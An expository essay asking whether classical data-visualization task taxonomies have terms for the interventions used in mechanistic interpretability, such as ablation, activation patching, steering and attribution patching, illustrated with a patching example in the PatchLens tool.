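# Causal intervention and the task taxonomies of data visualization

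## What visualization tasks are, and how interpretability researchers experiment on models

Data visualization turns data into charts, maps and diagrams, often interactive ones, so that people can work with the data visually. Visualization designers describe what people do with a visualization in general terms, such as "look up", "compare" or "summarize", and have published more than two dozen catalogues of these terms, called task taxonomies. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how a neural network computes its output. Much of this work consists of experiments in which researchers change a value inside the network, let the rest of the computation run, and observe the result. They often use visual tools to do this, and the designers of those tools have to decide which tasks to support.

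### Task abstraction

A task abstraction describes what a user does with a visualization in terms that do not depend on the field of work or the interface. *A Multi-Level Typology of Abstract Visualization Tasks* (Brehmer and Munzner, 2013) begins with someone reading a blog post after an American presidential election. A map in the post uses colour to show each state's winning candidate and margin of victory. The reader knows where Texas and California are, and compares their results out of casual interest.

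In abstract terms, this reader *enjoys* the map (there is no hypothesis to check and no audience to inform), *looks up* two regions and *compares* them. Those three verbs describe why the reader is using the map. Brehmer and Munzner also want a description to cover how the user carries out the task and what data the task involves. Here the "how" is only *encode*, their term for drawing data as a picture, because a static map has nothing to click or drag. The "what" is the values for two known regions.

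A small change in the situation can change the description of the task. A reader who did not know American geography would have to *locate* California before comparing anything, and would need state labels or a search box that the first reader would not. But the description can stay the same even when the subject matter is completely different. A biologist who checks the activity of two familiar genes on a chart also looks up and compares, so a designer can reuse ideas that worked for maps.

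Separating the "why" from the "how" also helps when two tools serve the same purpose. Brehmer and Munzner describe a user who wants to show colleagues the path between two points in a large tree diagram. SpaceTree and TreeJuxtaposer, two programs for viewing trees, both support this task but with different controls. In SpaceTree, selecting the path also filters out or condenses the branches around it, while TreeJuxtaposer lets the user rearrange areas of the tree so that the path stays visible.

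### From a problem to a design

Munzner, in *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* (2009), placed task abstraction inside a larger account of how designers work. The model has four levels, and each can go wrong in its own way:

1. The designer describes the users' problem in the users' own vocabulary. The risk is that they do not have this problem.
2. The designer translates the problem into abstract tasks and data types. The risk, in Munzner's phrase, is that "you're showing them the wrong thing".
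3. The designer chooses the views and controls that support those tasks. These may fail to get the information across.
4. The designer writes the algorithms that draw the views. These may be too slow.

The starting problem has to be fairly specific for a designer to translate it. Investigating gene activity levels together with the network of gene interactions is specific enough, but "cure disease" is too broad. Munzner's teaching slides for *Visualization Analysis & Design* frame the task half of the translation as the question of why the user is looking at the data.

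The output of each level is the input to the next, so a mistake at one level carries through to all the levels below it. Munzner gives an example from the early web, when designers noticed that people got lost while browsing. Many assumed that a picture of how pages link to one another would help. But people do not need a mental map of that enormous structure to find a page, so even a clever drawing gave them more to think about.

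A wrong abstraction is also hard to catch. According to Munzner, the real test is whether the intended users benefit from the tool in their own work, which no one can check until the views are designed and the code is written. If the tool then does badly, the fault may lie in the views or the code instead. Munzner adds that designers rarely go through the levels in strict order, and that what they learn at one level leads them to revise another, so they can still fix a poor abstraction if someone notices it.

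*A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* won the Ten Year Test of Time Award at the InfoVis conference in 2019, and Munzner has assigned it as course reading alongside a chapter on task abstraction.

### What happens during a run

Most interpretability experiments concern transformers, the type of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A run is one execution of the model on one input, including all the internal values and outputs it produces. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the process for readers with no technical background, roughly as follows.

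The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then updates the vector at every token position. An activation is the set of values the network computes at one internal location during a run, here the vector at one layer and one position. The residual stream is the series of activations at one position, one per layer.

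Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, but only from earlier ones, never from later ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

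$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the activation from the layer before and $h'_\ell$ is the same activation after attention has added its part. Since layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, the activation at any layer is the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have contributed.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software uses only the probabilities at the last position to choose the next token of the text. To produce another token, it appends the new one to the input and runs the model again.

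Researchers can inspect all of these values, at least in models whose weights are public. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe how TransformerLens, a widely used programming library, lets a researcher save, remove or replace activations partway through a run. They also describe the routine researchers follow with this access, which is to break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal against the model's behaviour. If the test fails, the researchers revise the parts or the proposal and start again.

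### Three ways to change a run

Researchers usually test by intervention. They set or change an internal value during a run, let the rest of the computation proceed, and observe the result. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) calls intervention the backbone of mechanistic interpretability. The three basic kinds all replace an activation $h$ with another vector $\tilde{h}$, and differ in where $\tilde{h}$ comes from.

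**Ablation** removes a component's contribution. The researcher sets its activation to zero, or to its average $\bar{h}$ over many inputs:

$$\tilde{h} = 0 \quad \text{or} \quad \tilde{h} = \bar{h}$$

The average is a gentler choice than zero, which can be far from anything the network normally computes at that location. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare ablation to lesion studies in neuroscience, where the loss of an ability after damage to a brain region suggests that the region was involved in that ability. Induction heads are attention components that help a model continue a repeated sequence (after A B C A B, the next item should be C). In a well-known use of ablation, researchers ablated these heads in small models, and the models became worse at using earlier text to predict later text. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary but, as Geiger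 and colleagues point out, shows little about what the component does.

**Activation patching** replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. The source run supplies the activation, the target run is the one that would otherwise have taken place, and the patched run is the result. For layer $\ell$ and position $i$,

$$\tilde{h}_\ell^i(x_{\text{target}}) = h_\ell^i(x_{\text{source}})$$

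where $x$ is the input text. This is closer to a test of sufficiency: does moving this one activation bring the source run's behaviour along with it? (Usage varies. Some researchers, Barez and colleagues among them, count ablation as a form of patching with zero or an average as the inserted value. Geiger and colleagues would keep the term for values taken from another run.)

**Activation steering** pushes an activation along a chosen direction $v$, by an amount $\alpha$ that the researcher can turn up or down:

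$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

A common way to find $v$ is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Researchers have used this method to find a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse a request. But steering can control behaviour without explaining it. Geiger and colleagues consider an activation that takes the same value on every possible input. Patching it never changes the output, because every source run has the same value, but steering it might well change the output by forcing the network into a state that no real input would produce.

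In all three cases the researcher needs an outcome measure, a number $M$ by which to judge the effect. Barez and colleagues define the effect as the measure in the original run minus the measure in the changed run:

$$s = M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{changed}}$$

$M$ is typically the difference in score between two possible next words. If the first word scores 3 points higher than the second before an intervention and 2 points lower afterwards, the effect is $3 - (-2) = 5$.

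### One patch from start to finish

Lincroft and colleagues built PatchLens, a browser tool that lets non-experts do patching experiments. They illustrate it with a three-run experiment on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model with public weights.

- In the source run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Its top prediction for the next word is "Paris".
- In the target run, it receives "The Colosseum is in the city of". Its top prediction is "Rome".
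- In the patched run, it receives the Colosseum prompt again. When the computation reaches layer 20, the software replaces the activation at position 5 with the one from the same place in the source run. The remaining layers then compute as usual, and the top prediction is now "Paris".

Each landmark's name ends at position 5. The model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, and the last of these, "um", is the fifth token of the prompt. In the source prompt, the fifth token is "Tower". Apart from the landmark names, the two prompts are worded identically. If they differed in other ways too, the researcher could not tell which difference the activation had carried across.

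The prompt stays the same in the patched run, so the model still receives the word "Colosseum", and everything it computes before layer 20 is the same as in the target run. The patch can't affect any position before the fifth, because each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. In the later layers, the patch's effect spreads from the fifth position to those after it until it reaches the last position, where the model outputs the next word.

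Before patching, the user can read the activation without changing it, using PatchLens's logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to an activation from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. For the activation at "Tower" in layer 20, it ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. This suggests that the activation contains information about the tower's location, but a model can contain information that it never uses. The patch provides evidence that the model uses this information, because changing the activation changed the answer. Since "France" outranked "Paris" in the readout, the later layers probably still had to combine the inserted vector with "in the city of" to produce the answer.

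Lincroft and colleagues note that one successful patch does not show that the information is stored only at that location, or that the same location would matter for another pair of landmarks. A successful patch can also mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites work in which patching part of an activation changed a model's behaviour through a previously dormant pathway instead of the one that normally produces that behaviour. A patch that changes nothing is even harder to interpret. Lincroft and colleagues take it to mean that the relevant information lies elsewhere, but Barez and colleagues observe that networks often have several redundant routes to the same output, so a second route may have compensated for the change.

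The choice of prompts and outcome measure can also change the findings, according to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026). For these reasons, researchers usually perform a sweep, in which they repeat the patch over many layers, positions and prompt pairs and look for a pattern in the results.

Visualization designers have begun to build tools for this kind of work. *ConceptViz* (2025) presents a visual system for exploring the concepts inside language models, and *From Attribution to Action* (2026) lists activation steering among its functions. A designer who follows the nested model has to restate such an experiment as abstract tasks before choosing views or controls. Parts of the Eiffel Tower experiment are easy to restate. The user looks up an activation at a known layer and position, and at the end compares "Rome" with "Paris". Between those two steps, however, the user changes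 the system that produces the data and runs it again, and the second answer does not exist until then. Do the taxonomies have a term for that step, and if not, are designers who rely on them likely to build the wrong tool?

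## How far classical taxonomies assume fixed data

Five widely used general taxonomies have no term for changing the system that produced the data and rerunning it. But they differ in how read-only they are, because a user can change three different things.

Suppose a tool has saved a language model's top ten predictions for the Colosseum prompt, along with their scores. Sorting the list or hiding everything below third place changes the display. Deleting a prediction, or adding a column for the gap between each score and the highest one, changes the stored data. Patching an activation and running the model again changes the process that generates the data, and produces a new list that the user could not have calculated from the old one.

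A task is read-only if it never re-runs the system that produced the data, though it may change the display or compute from stored data. Sorting a list and adding a column computed from stored data are both read-only. Deleting a prediction is harder to classify, because it alters the data without running the model. The criticism that taxonomies assume fixed data could therefore mean that their users never add or remove anything, or only that their users never re-run the model. The evidence for these two claims is quite different.

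### Lists about looking at data

The oldest of the five comes from Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*. It pairs seven types of data, such as trees, networks and data over time, with seven tasks:

- overview (see the whole collection)
- zoom (move in on items of interest)
- filter (remove uninteresting items from view)
- details-on-demand (select an item to read more about it)
- relate (see relationships among items)
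- history (keep a record of actions, to undo, replay or refine them)
- extract (save a subset of the items, or the settings of a query)

The first five change only the display. Extract copies part of the stored data and leaves the original unchanged. In replay, the software repeats the user's own actions, such as a series of zooms and filters, rather than the process that produced the data.

In *A Design Space of Visualization Tasks*, Schulz, Nocke and colleagues (2013) called this list and a 1990 list by Wehrend and Lewis the field's two quasi-standards. They added that both lists may have this status simply because they have been around for so long.

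Yi, Kang and colleagues (2007), in *Toward a Deeper Understanding of the Role of Interaction in Information Visualization*, started from software. They went through 59 papers and 51 systems, collected 311 interaction techniques, and grouped them by what the user wants to achieve. This gave seven intents: select, explore, reconfigure, encode, abstract or elaborate, filter, and connect. Each has a short gloss in the user's voice, and six of the seven glosses begin with "show me". (The exception is select, which means marking an item so as not to lose track of it.)

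Yi and colleagues come close to stating the read-only assumption outright. They write that the data "usually remain unchanged" when a user filters, so the hidden items come back once the user resets the conditions. They also think that interaction techniques in visualization are designed more for adjusting the picture than for entering data, because far more data flows from the system to the user than back. They define an interaction technique as a feature that lets users manipulate and interpret representations, and they built their collection on that definition. A button that re-runs a simulation would not easily meet it, so its absence from their results is unsurprising.

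Yi and colleagues do not claim to have covered everything. They describe one technique that fits none of their categories, a movable level that helps users compare the heights of bars in a 3D chart. They also left out undo and changes of settings because most software has them. Their list fairly represents what visualization systems offered in 2007, which was overwhelmingly control over the display.

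### Nearly 200 questions about five tables

In *Low-Level Components of Analytic Activity in Information Visualization*, Amar, Eagan and Stasko (2005) started from students' questions about data rather than from software. In spring 2004 they gave students on a visualization course five data sets of 78 to 5,164 entries, covering cereals, mutual funds, cars, films and grocery shoppers. Each student picked two, looked over the variables, and wrote down hypotheses, tasks or questions. The students then tried to answer their questions with four commercial visualization tools.

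This produced 196 usable questions, which the researchers sorted into ten tasks. Four look up, pick out or order entries (retrieve value, filter, find extremum, sort), five describe a whole set of entries (determine range, characterize distribution, find anomalies, cluster, correlate), and one calculates a new number from the set (compute derived value). The researchers left out operations that belong to particular software, such as zooming, so "filter" means finding the entries that meet some condition, however the tool shows them. They also left out comparison, because simple comparisons seemed too basic to count as a task and open-ended ones (how does one car compare to another?) seemed too broad. Yi and colleagues likewise considered a "compare" category but dropped it as a higher-level goal.

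Of the five taxonomies, "Low-Level Components of Analytic Activity in Information Visualization" most thoroughly treats data as fixed. All ten of its tasks apply to data the analyst already has, and six of the definitions open with "Given a set of data cases". Only the "compute derived value" task adds anything, such as averages, totals and counts.

The students' questions are weak evidence about what analysts want, because the assignment fixed the data. A student with a table of cars cannot fit a heavier engine and measure the mileage again. One question that did not fit the ten tasks was "How do mutual funds get rated?", which is about the process behind the numbers. With only the table, the student could look for features that highly rated funds share, but could not alter a fund and have the agency rate it again. Amar and colleagues treated this as a higher-level question that could guide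 exploration.

Amar and colleagues had doubts about their method. The students had seen the tools before writing their questions, and one tool, Spotfire, offered scatterplots, which may be why they asked so often about correlations. Amar and colleagues also thought that professionals, such as drug discovery researchers or intelligence analysts, might supply new tasks, since experts spend more of their time forming and testing hypotheses. Interpretability researchers spend much of their time this way too.

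### Taxonomies that let users change the data

*Interactive Dynamics for Visual Analysis* (Heer and Shneiderman, 2012) lists twelve types of task in three groups. The first group specifies the data and the view (visualize, filter, sort, derive), the second manipulates the view (select, navigate, coordinate, organize), and the third concerns the process of analysis (record, annotate, share, guide).

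Derive goes further here than in the 2005 list. It includes rescaling a variable, fitting a regression curve and, most ambitiously, running statistical tests. Each of these adds to the stored data but starts from data the analyst already holds. Fitting a regression curve to a shop's sales from last year, for example, produces a new object but no new sales. Heer and Shneiderman say that their discussion of derived data "only scratches the surface", and that frameworks joining visualization to modelling and forecasting were still emerging. They also leave out data wrangling, the cleaning and combining of data sets before analysis, because it needs a longer treatment than they could give it.

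They also do not assume that data never changes. They point out that a saved selection can apply to live data, with items entering and leaving it as their values change, and they ask whether a bookmarked view should keep the old data or show the latest. The taxonomy therefore assumes that the data may change, but not because the analyst acts on its source.

In 1996, the same year as Shneiderman's list, Chuah and Roth published a classification of basic operations that included editing data. As summarized in the survey by Yi and colleagues, it has groups for operations on graphics, sets, and data. The data group has four entries: add, delete, derived attributes, and "other".

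The *Multi-Level Typology* of Brehmer and Munzner absorbed most of this, and it is the hardest of the five to call read-only. One of its reasons for using a visualization is to *produce*, which means generating something new, such as derived data, annotations or screenshots. Several of its methods add to the data or remove from it:

- *Import* brings in new data elements, which the user may load from an outside source or create by hand.
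- *Derive* computes new elements from existing ones, and the results have to persist.
- *Annotate* attaches notes or labels, which can become a new attribute of the data.
- *Filter* usually hides elements for a while, but can also delete them for good, as when someone removes outliers caused by typing errors.

Brehmer and Munzner illustrate this with Overview, a tool for exploring large collections of documents. The software first computes a two-dimensional layout from a table of distances between documents, and separately groups the documents into clusters. The user then explores both views and tags the clusters of interest. The output of each step is the input to the next, and the collection ends up with a category it did not have at the start.

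The new values in this example come from old values or from the user's judgement. *Import* adds a third possibility, an outside source, but the typology does not describe how that source produced the data. "Import" would apply equally to a researcher loading results from a patched model run in a separate program and to one loading a downloaded file of election results.

In Brehmer and Munzner's typology, *change* means altering how the picture encodes the data, for example with a new colour scale or chart type, rather than altering the data itself. When they matched older vocabularies to their own, they also put "change parameters" in this category.

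Brehmer and Munzner's typology is more permissive about what a task applies to. They describe their attitude as "bring your own what" and require only that a designer state the input and output of each task in a sequence. A designer could write "a language model" as the input, but the typology's methods would then be ways of drawing the model, rearranging it or adding elements to a display of it.

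The table sorts the terms of the five taxonomies by what they change. It leaves out terms for recording and sharing work, such as history and guide.

| Taxonomy | Display | Stored data | Process that generates the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shneiderman (1996) | overview, zoom, filter, details-on-demand, relate | none (extract only copies) | none |
| Amar and colleagues (2005) | none (the tasks are questions about data) | compute derived value | none |
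| Yi and colleagues (2007) | all seven intents | none, or rarely filter | none |
| Heer and Shneiderman (2012) | visualize, filter, sort, select, navigate, coordinate, organize | derive, annotate | none |
| Brehmer and Munzner (2013) | encode, select, navigate, arrange, change, filter, aggregate | import, derive, annotate, filter (if permanent) | none |

The line between the first two columns is rough. In *What is Interaction for Data Visualization?*, Dimara and Perin (2020) found that researchers disagree about filtering in particular. Some place it at the level of the data, others place it at the level of the view, and one framework allows both.

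### Two possible exceptions

Two items in the older literature come closer to intervention than anything in the table. In 2004, a year before the list of ten tasks, Amar and Stasko proposed six precepts for designing visualizations that support complex decisions, one of which was to help the user "formulate cause and effect". Brehmer and Munzner classify this under *discover*, their term for generating and testing hypotheses.

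The precept "formulate cause and effect" describes a goal that people can pursue with or without an experiment. Patching experiments are meant to find causes, but someone who notices in a fixed table that heavier cars use more fuel, and concludes that weight raises consumption, has also formulated a cause and an effect. In the Eiffel Tower example, the precept covers both the logit lens reading and the patch that followed it, and does not separate them. Amar and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that they had not worked out how the precepts relate to concrete, low-level tasks.

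The other item, "perform simulations", is much closer to an operation. It appears in the slides for Brehmer and Munzner's 2013 talk presenting their typology. One slide shows how they laid out the terms from five earlier lists in a large diagram and grouped similar ones together. They put "perform simulations" in a group with "calculate", "derive", "compute" and "approximate".

The item is not among Heer and Shneiderman's twelve types or the ten tasks of Amar and colleagues, which leaves three of the five lists: Springmeyer and colleagues (1992), Chuah and Roth (1996), and Gotz and Zhou (2008). Chuah and Roth are the most likely source, perhaps by way of their "other" category, because the item's neighbours in the diagram include "derive attributes", "add data objects" and "delete objects", which closely match the data operations in their classification. The item could also be from Springmeyer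 and colleagues, who were classifying scientific data analysis, where simulations are common.

The item is missing from the finished typology and from the long table in the published paper that matches older vocabulary to new. Judging by the group it was in, Brehmer and Munzner probably folded it into *derive*. That would be natural when sorting terms by what they produce, because a simulation and an average both produce new numbers. But a simulation, unlike an average, needs a model and settings as well as data, and a designer who reads "derive" has no reason to provide for the model or the settings.

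They also had trouble drawing the line between display and data. In a note on the diagram in their slides, they ask whether interacting with data can be separated from interacting with representations, and whether they should care about cleaning and wrangling.

### Interaction beyond the famous lists

The wider literature on interaction is less restrictive. Dimara and Perin reviewed 59 papers, chosen with the help of visualization researchers, to find out what the field means by "interaction." They found interactions that change the data, create new data, or steer a statistical model. In their own classification, "input" actions work on raw values (adding, editing, importing), while "processing" actions transform those values (filtering, summarizing) or change a statistical model or its parameters.

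Steering a statistical model is the closest thing in the review to an intervention, since the user changes a model and the computer recalculates. But a statistical model in a visualization tool summarizes data the tool already has. If an analyst adjusts a model that groups news articles by topic, the groups change but the articles stay the same. In interpretability research, researchers study the model itself, and each intervention on it produces new data in the form of activations and outputs.

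Dimara and Perin's definition of interaction covers a patching experiment in a visual tool. It requires a person with some purpose related to data, at least one action, and a response from the interface that the person recognizes as a response. They deliberately do not require an immediate response, because a system may take a long time to compute a statistical model. The definition therefore does not explain why the taxonomies omit patching experiments. Dimara and Perin also complain that even changes to stored data get little coverage, since few taxonomies include inserting missing knowledge or outside context.

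### The complaint from input visualization

Other researchers have objected to the assumption that data already exist for a different reason. Huron and Willett (2021), in *Visualizations as Data Input?*, study "input visualizations", which people use to collect data as well as to show it. After the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011, the *New York Times* published an empty grid with one axis running from negative to positive and the other from insignificant to significant. Readers supplied the data by clicking on the spot that matched their view of the event and writing a comment. The grid collected 13,864 comments.

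According to Huron and Willett, most approaches to visualization assume that the designer knows the data or its characteristics in advance, that the main aim is to reveal patterns in the data, and that interacting with the visualization does not change the underlying data. They argue that input visualizations therefore cause problems for taxonomies of interaction. The third assumption describes Yi and colleagues' list well but is too sweeping for the field as a whole, since Chuah and Roth included "add" and "delete" in 1996, and Brehmer and Munzner included *import* and *annotate* in 2013.

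Huron and Willett also suggest that the assumption has lasted because many people in the field regard raw data as inherently truthful, so a tool that lets users alter it looks like a tool for deception. Versions of Excel that let users change a number in the spreadsheet by dragging a point on a chart caused an outcry. Huron and Willett reply that there are good reasons to change data, including correcting errors and tuning a model's parameters.

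Input visualization is only partly parallel to interpretability, because the person supplies the new values. Some news sites, for example, invite readers to draw how they think a line on a chart continues before revealing the real one. An interpretability researcher could likewise draw the expected result of a patch, but that would only be a prediction, and the researcher would still have to run the patched model to see what it does. A taxonomy that included data entry could therefore still lack a term for intervention.

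Bressa, Louis and colleagues (2024) later analysed 50 examples in *Input Visualization* and repeated the complaint that most approaches start from existing datasets. Huron and Willett are co-authors, so the paper adds examples to the same argument rather than independent support.

### Are the old lists still in use?

At least one recent survey, *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026), still relies on the classical taxonomies. It examines 48 papers on systems in which a language model helps people make or read visualizations. Its overall framework comes from a 1999 account of how software turns data into pictures. For the category of data transformation, it uses the tasks of Amar and colleagues, which were based on questions students had written 22 years earlier. The survey refers to seven of these tasks but lists all ten.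 For interaction, it uses Dimara and Perin's definition but changes "person" to "actor" so that a language model can count as one.

Brossier and colleagues observe that people in visualization commonly assume the data is known and available. They think this is true in most contexts, but someone exploring a topic may arrive at a question that the data in hand cannot answer. They therefore added a category called data retrieval, for fetching data from outside sources. This gives the user more data, but only data that already exists somewhere. Their survey concerns language models as assistants, not as objects of study, so one would not expect it to include experiments on them. It does suggest that a designer who consults recent work will still come across the 2005 list and its assumption that someone else has supplied the data set.

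### The version of the charge that survives

Some classical taxonomies include more than looking at data. Heer and Shneiderman's includes deriving new values, and Brehmer and Munzner's also includes importing, annotating and deleting. Users never alter the stored data in Shneiderman's list and usually do not in Yi and colleagues' list, but they can in Brehmer and Munzner's, which designers would most likely turn to for a full task description.

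It is true, more narrowly, that none of the five taxonomies has a term for changing the process that generates the data and running it again to see what happens. But none of them rules out such a task, and *import* or *produce* would cover the results of an experiment. The claim applies only to general-purpose taxonomies, because specialists in visualizing simulations had already described re-running a model as a task.

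The absence may also have been a decision about scope. Schulz and colleagues report that researchers commonly understand visualization tasks as activities people carry out on a visual representation of data. On that understanding, an analyst runs a model before or after using the visualization, much as a biologist does bench work before making a chart. This separation was easier to defend when the experiment and the chart were in different places, but in PatchLens the user reads an activation, patches it and sees the new prediction in the same browser window.

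## What separates an intervention from viewing or deriving data

When a PatchLens user clicks a cell in the grid, the tool lists the words that the logit lens ranks highest for that activation. When the user drags the same cell onto the other prompt's grid, the tool performs a patch, as Lincroft and colleagues describe. Both actions start from the same cell and end with words on the screen, but only the drag runs the model with a changed activation. A task description therefore can't distinguish an intervention from a reading by the user's gesture or the appearance of the result.

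### The parts of an intervention

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of an intervention with a formula. In slightly different notation, it is

$$I = M\big(f(x \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow \tilde{h}))\big) - M\big(f(x)\big)$$

The formula has five parts: a model $f$, an input $x$, a location $n$ inside the model, an operation on the activation there, and an outcome measure $M$. The term "do", from the theory of causality, means that the researcher sets the value at $n$ to $\tilde{h}$, whatever the earlier layers computed. The formula subtracts the original run's outcome from the changed run's, which reverses the order in Barez and colleagues' version.

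In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the five parts are Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the Colosseum prompt, position 5 at layer 20, replacing the activation there, and an outcome measure such as the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome".

Changing any of the five parts changes the question. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the inserted activations come from an Italian version of the prompt, the patch helps find where the model stores the language of the text. If they come from "The Louvre is in", it helps find the components that deal with the landmark. A tool that recorded only the target prompt and the patch location would describe these two experiments identically.

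A claim about more than one prompt needs even more detail than a claim about one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines the reported number as an average score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Without both distributions, a reader cannot tell what was averaged.

### A test, and two models with the same record

The five parts specify an intervention, but a designer also needs to know which questions require one. A simple test is whether someone can compute the answer from what the original run recorded, without rerunning the network's computations that follow the altered location. If so, the task is viewing or deriving data; otherwise, it needs a new run.

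Suppose a tiny model computes an output $y$ from two internal values, $a$ and $b$. One run records $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $y = 1$. At least two models fit this record:

- a product, $y = a \times b$
- a capped sum, $y = \min(1, a + b)$, which adds the values but never goes above 1

A chart of the recorded values looks the same for both models, and so does anything an analyst derives from those values, such as an average or a ratio. But if the researcher sets $a$ to zero and lets the model finish, the product gives $0 \times 1 = 0$ and the capped sum gives $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$. An analyst can't determine which result would occur from the recorded values, because they are compatible with both models.

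*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a physical example of the same problem. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look, weigh and feel the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference.

Interpretability researchers usually have the model's weights, so they know which function they are dealing with, but they still have to evaluate it at a new value to learn its output there. Someone who did this on paper would be executing the later computation by hand.

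The result also depends on the direction of the intervention. When the values are all 0 or 1, the product is a logical AND and the capped sum is a logical OR. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two gates to explain why patching into a working run and patching into a broken one can give different results. If both inputs start at 1, setting either one to 0 changes the product but leaves the capped sum at 1, so a researcher who tests inputs one at a time would miss both inputs of the capped sum. If both inputs start at 0, changing one to 1 raises the capped sum to 1 and leaves the product at 0.

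### What a gradient can estimate

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when a value changes very slightly. Software can compute it from the original run and multiply it by the size of a proposed change to estimate the effect.

For the product, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $b$, which is 1. Setting $a$ to zero is a change of $-1$, so the estimated effect is $-1$ and the estimated output is 0, which is correct. For the capped sum, $a + b$ is 2, which is above the cap, so a tiny change in either value doesn't change the output and both gradients are zero. The estimated output stays at 1, which is correct as long as only one value changes.

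| Values set to zero | Product: actual $y$ | Product: estimated $y$ | Capped sum: actual $y$ | Capped sum: estimated $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The estimates fail when both values change. For the product, adding the two estimated effects counts the loss twice. For the capped sum, neither input matters judging by the gradients, yet removing both takes the output from 1 to 0.

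The capped sum comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses it to show a weakness of gradients and of changing one input at a time. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, compares each value with its value in a reference run. If both inputs are zero in the reference run, DeepLIFT divides the total change of 1 equally between $a$ and $b$. The two scores add up to the joint effect, but removing $a$ alone has an effect of zero, not one half. No pair of scores that are simply added together could describe all three interventions.

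Addition without a cap avoids this problem, because the gradient estimate is then exact for any change to any set of inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an ADDER gate and lists it with AND and OR as a building block of circuits.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching applies the gradient method to a whole network. The software runs the source and target prompts once each, then makes one backward pass to find the gradient of the outcome measure at every location in the target run. The estimated effect of a patch is

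$$\hat{I} = \nabla_h M \cdot (\tilde{h} - h)$$

where $h$ is the activation in the target run and $\tilde{h}$ is the one from the source run. This gives an estimate for every location at once, whereas real patching needs a new run for each. Kramár and colleagues describe the method as taking a linear approximation to the rest of the model rather than re-running it.

Under the test, this counts as deriving data. A tool that had saved the activations but not the gradients would need the model again for the backward pass, but that pass works on the unaltered run. The result is exact for small changes and estimates what a patch would do.

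The estimate is sometimes poor. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimates with real patching effects for the connections between components and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with the estimates about twice as large as the real effects. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways the method misses important components. One is saturation, as in the capped sum, where the output is flat around the current value but not further away. The other is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later components, and if these effects nearly cancel, a small error in one can make the estimated total far too small.

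*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested the method on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error varied from about 7% to 69% of the full range of effects. In GPT-2, an early language model, one attention head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the later network's response to the change, which the software estimates without executing, rather than to the patched component itself.

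Some repairs to the approximation run more of the network. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights after certain changes and use the linear approximation only for the steps that follow. Zhang and Wang first add a term for the curvature of the outcome measure, which requires another backward pass but no run with altered activations. This term moved the GPT-2 head from 27th to 12th. On one task with a different model, however, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the change was too large for the approximation. They reduced the error to 18% by dividing the change into five steps and evaluating the network again at each one. After the first step, the later layers run on a partly altered activation, so by the test the software has begun to intervene.

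Some cases therefore fall between deriving and intervening. A designer can describe a method by how much of the later computation the software runs on the altered value. It runs none in plain attribution patching, one step in the attention repair, and all of it in a real patch. Researchers also combine the two tasks. Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking all locations by their estimates and then checking the top ones with real patches.

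### Cases near the line

The test is easy to apply to most tasks, but a few need more care. In the table, an internal change is a change to an activation while the model is running.

| Task | Needs a new run? | Internal change? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a component in a diagram | no | no |
| Read an activation with the logit lens | no | no |
| Estimate a patch from gradients | no | no |
| Ablate a component | yes | yes |
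| Edit the prompt | yes | no |
| Edit the model's weights | yes | no, the change comes before the run |
| Look up a stored patching result | no | only in the earlier run |

Hiding an attention head differs from ablating it, though the controls for the two could look identical. Where a diagram has a checkbox beside each head, clearing the box in one tool hides the head and leaves the prediction unchanged. In another tool, it removes the head's contribution and reruns the later layers, so the prediction may change.

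Because layers add to the residual stream, software could also subtract the head's recorded contribution from the final vector and score the words again without rerunning the layers. This is deriving, and it captures the head's direct effect but leaves out anything that later layers would have done differently. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup heads", which do little in a normal run but take over when a researcher disables another head. They cite work in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, if a head directly adds 10 points to the right answer's score, subtraction predicts a loss of 10 points, but ablating the head lowers the score by only 3.

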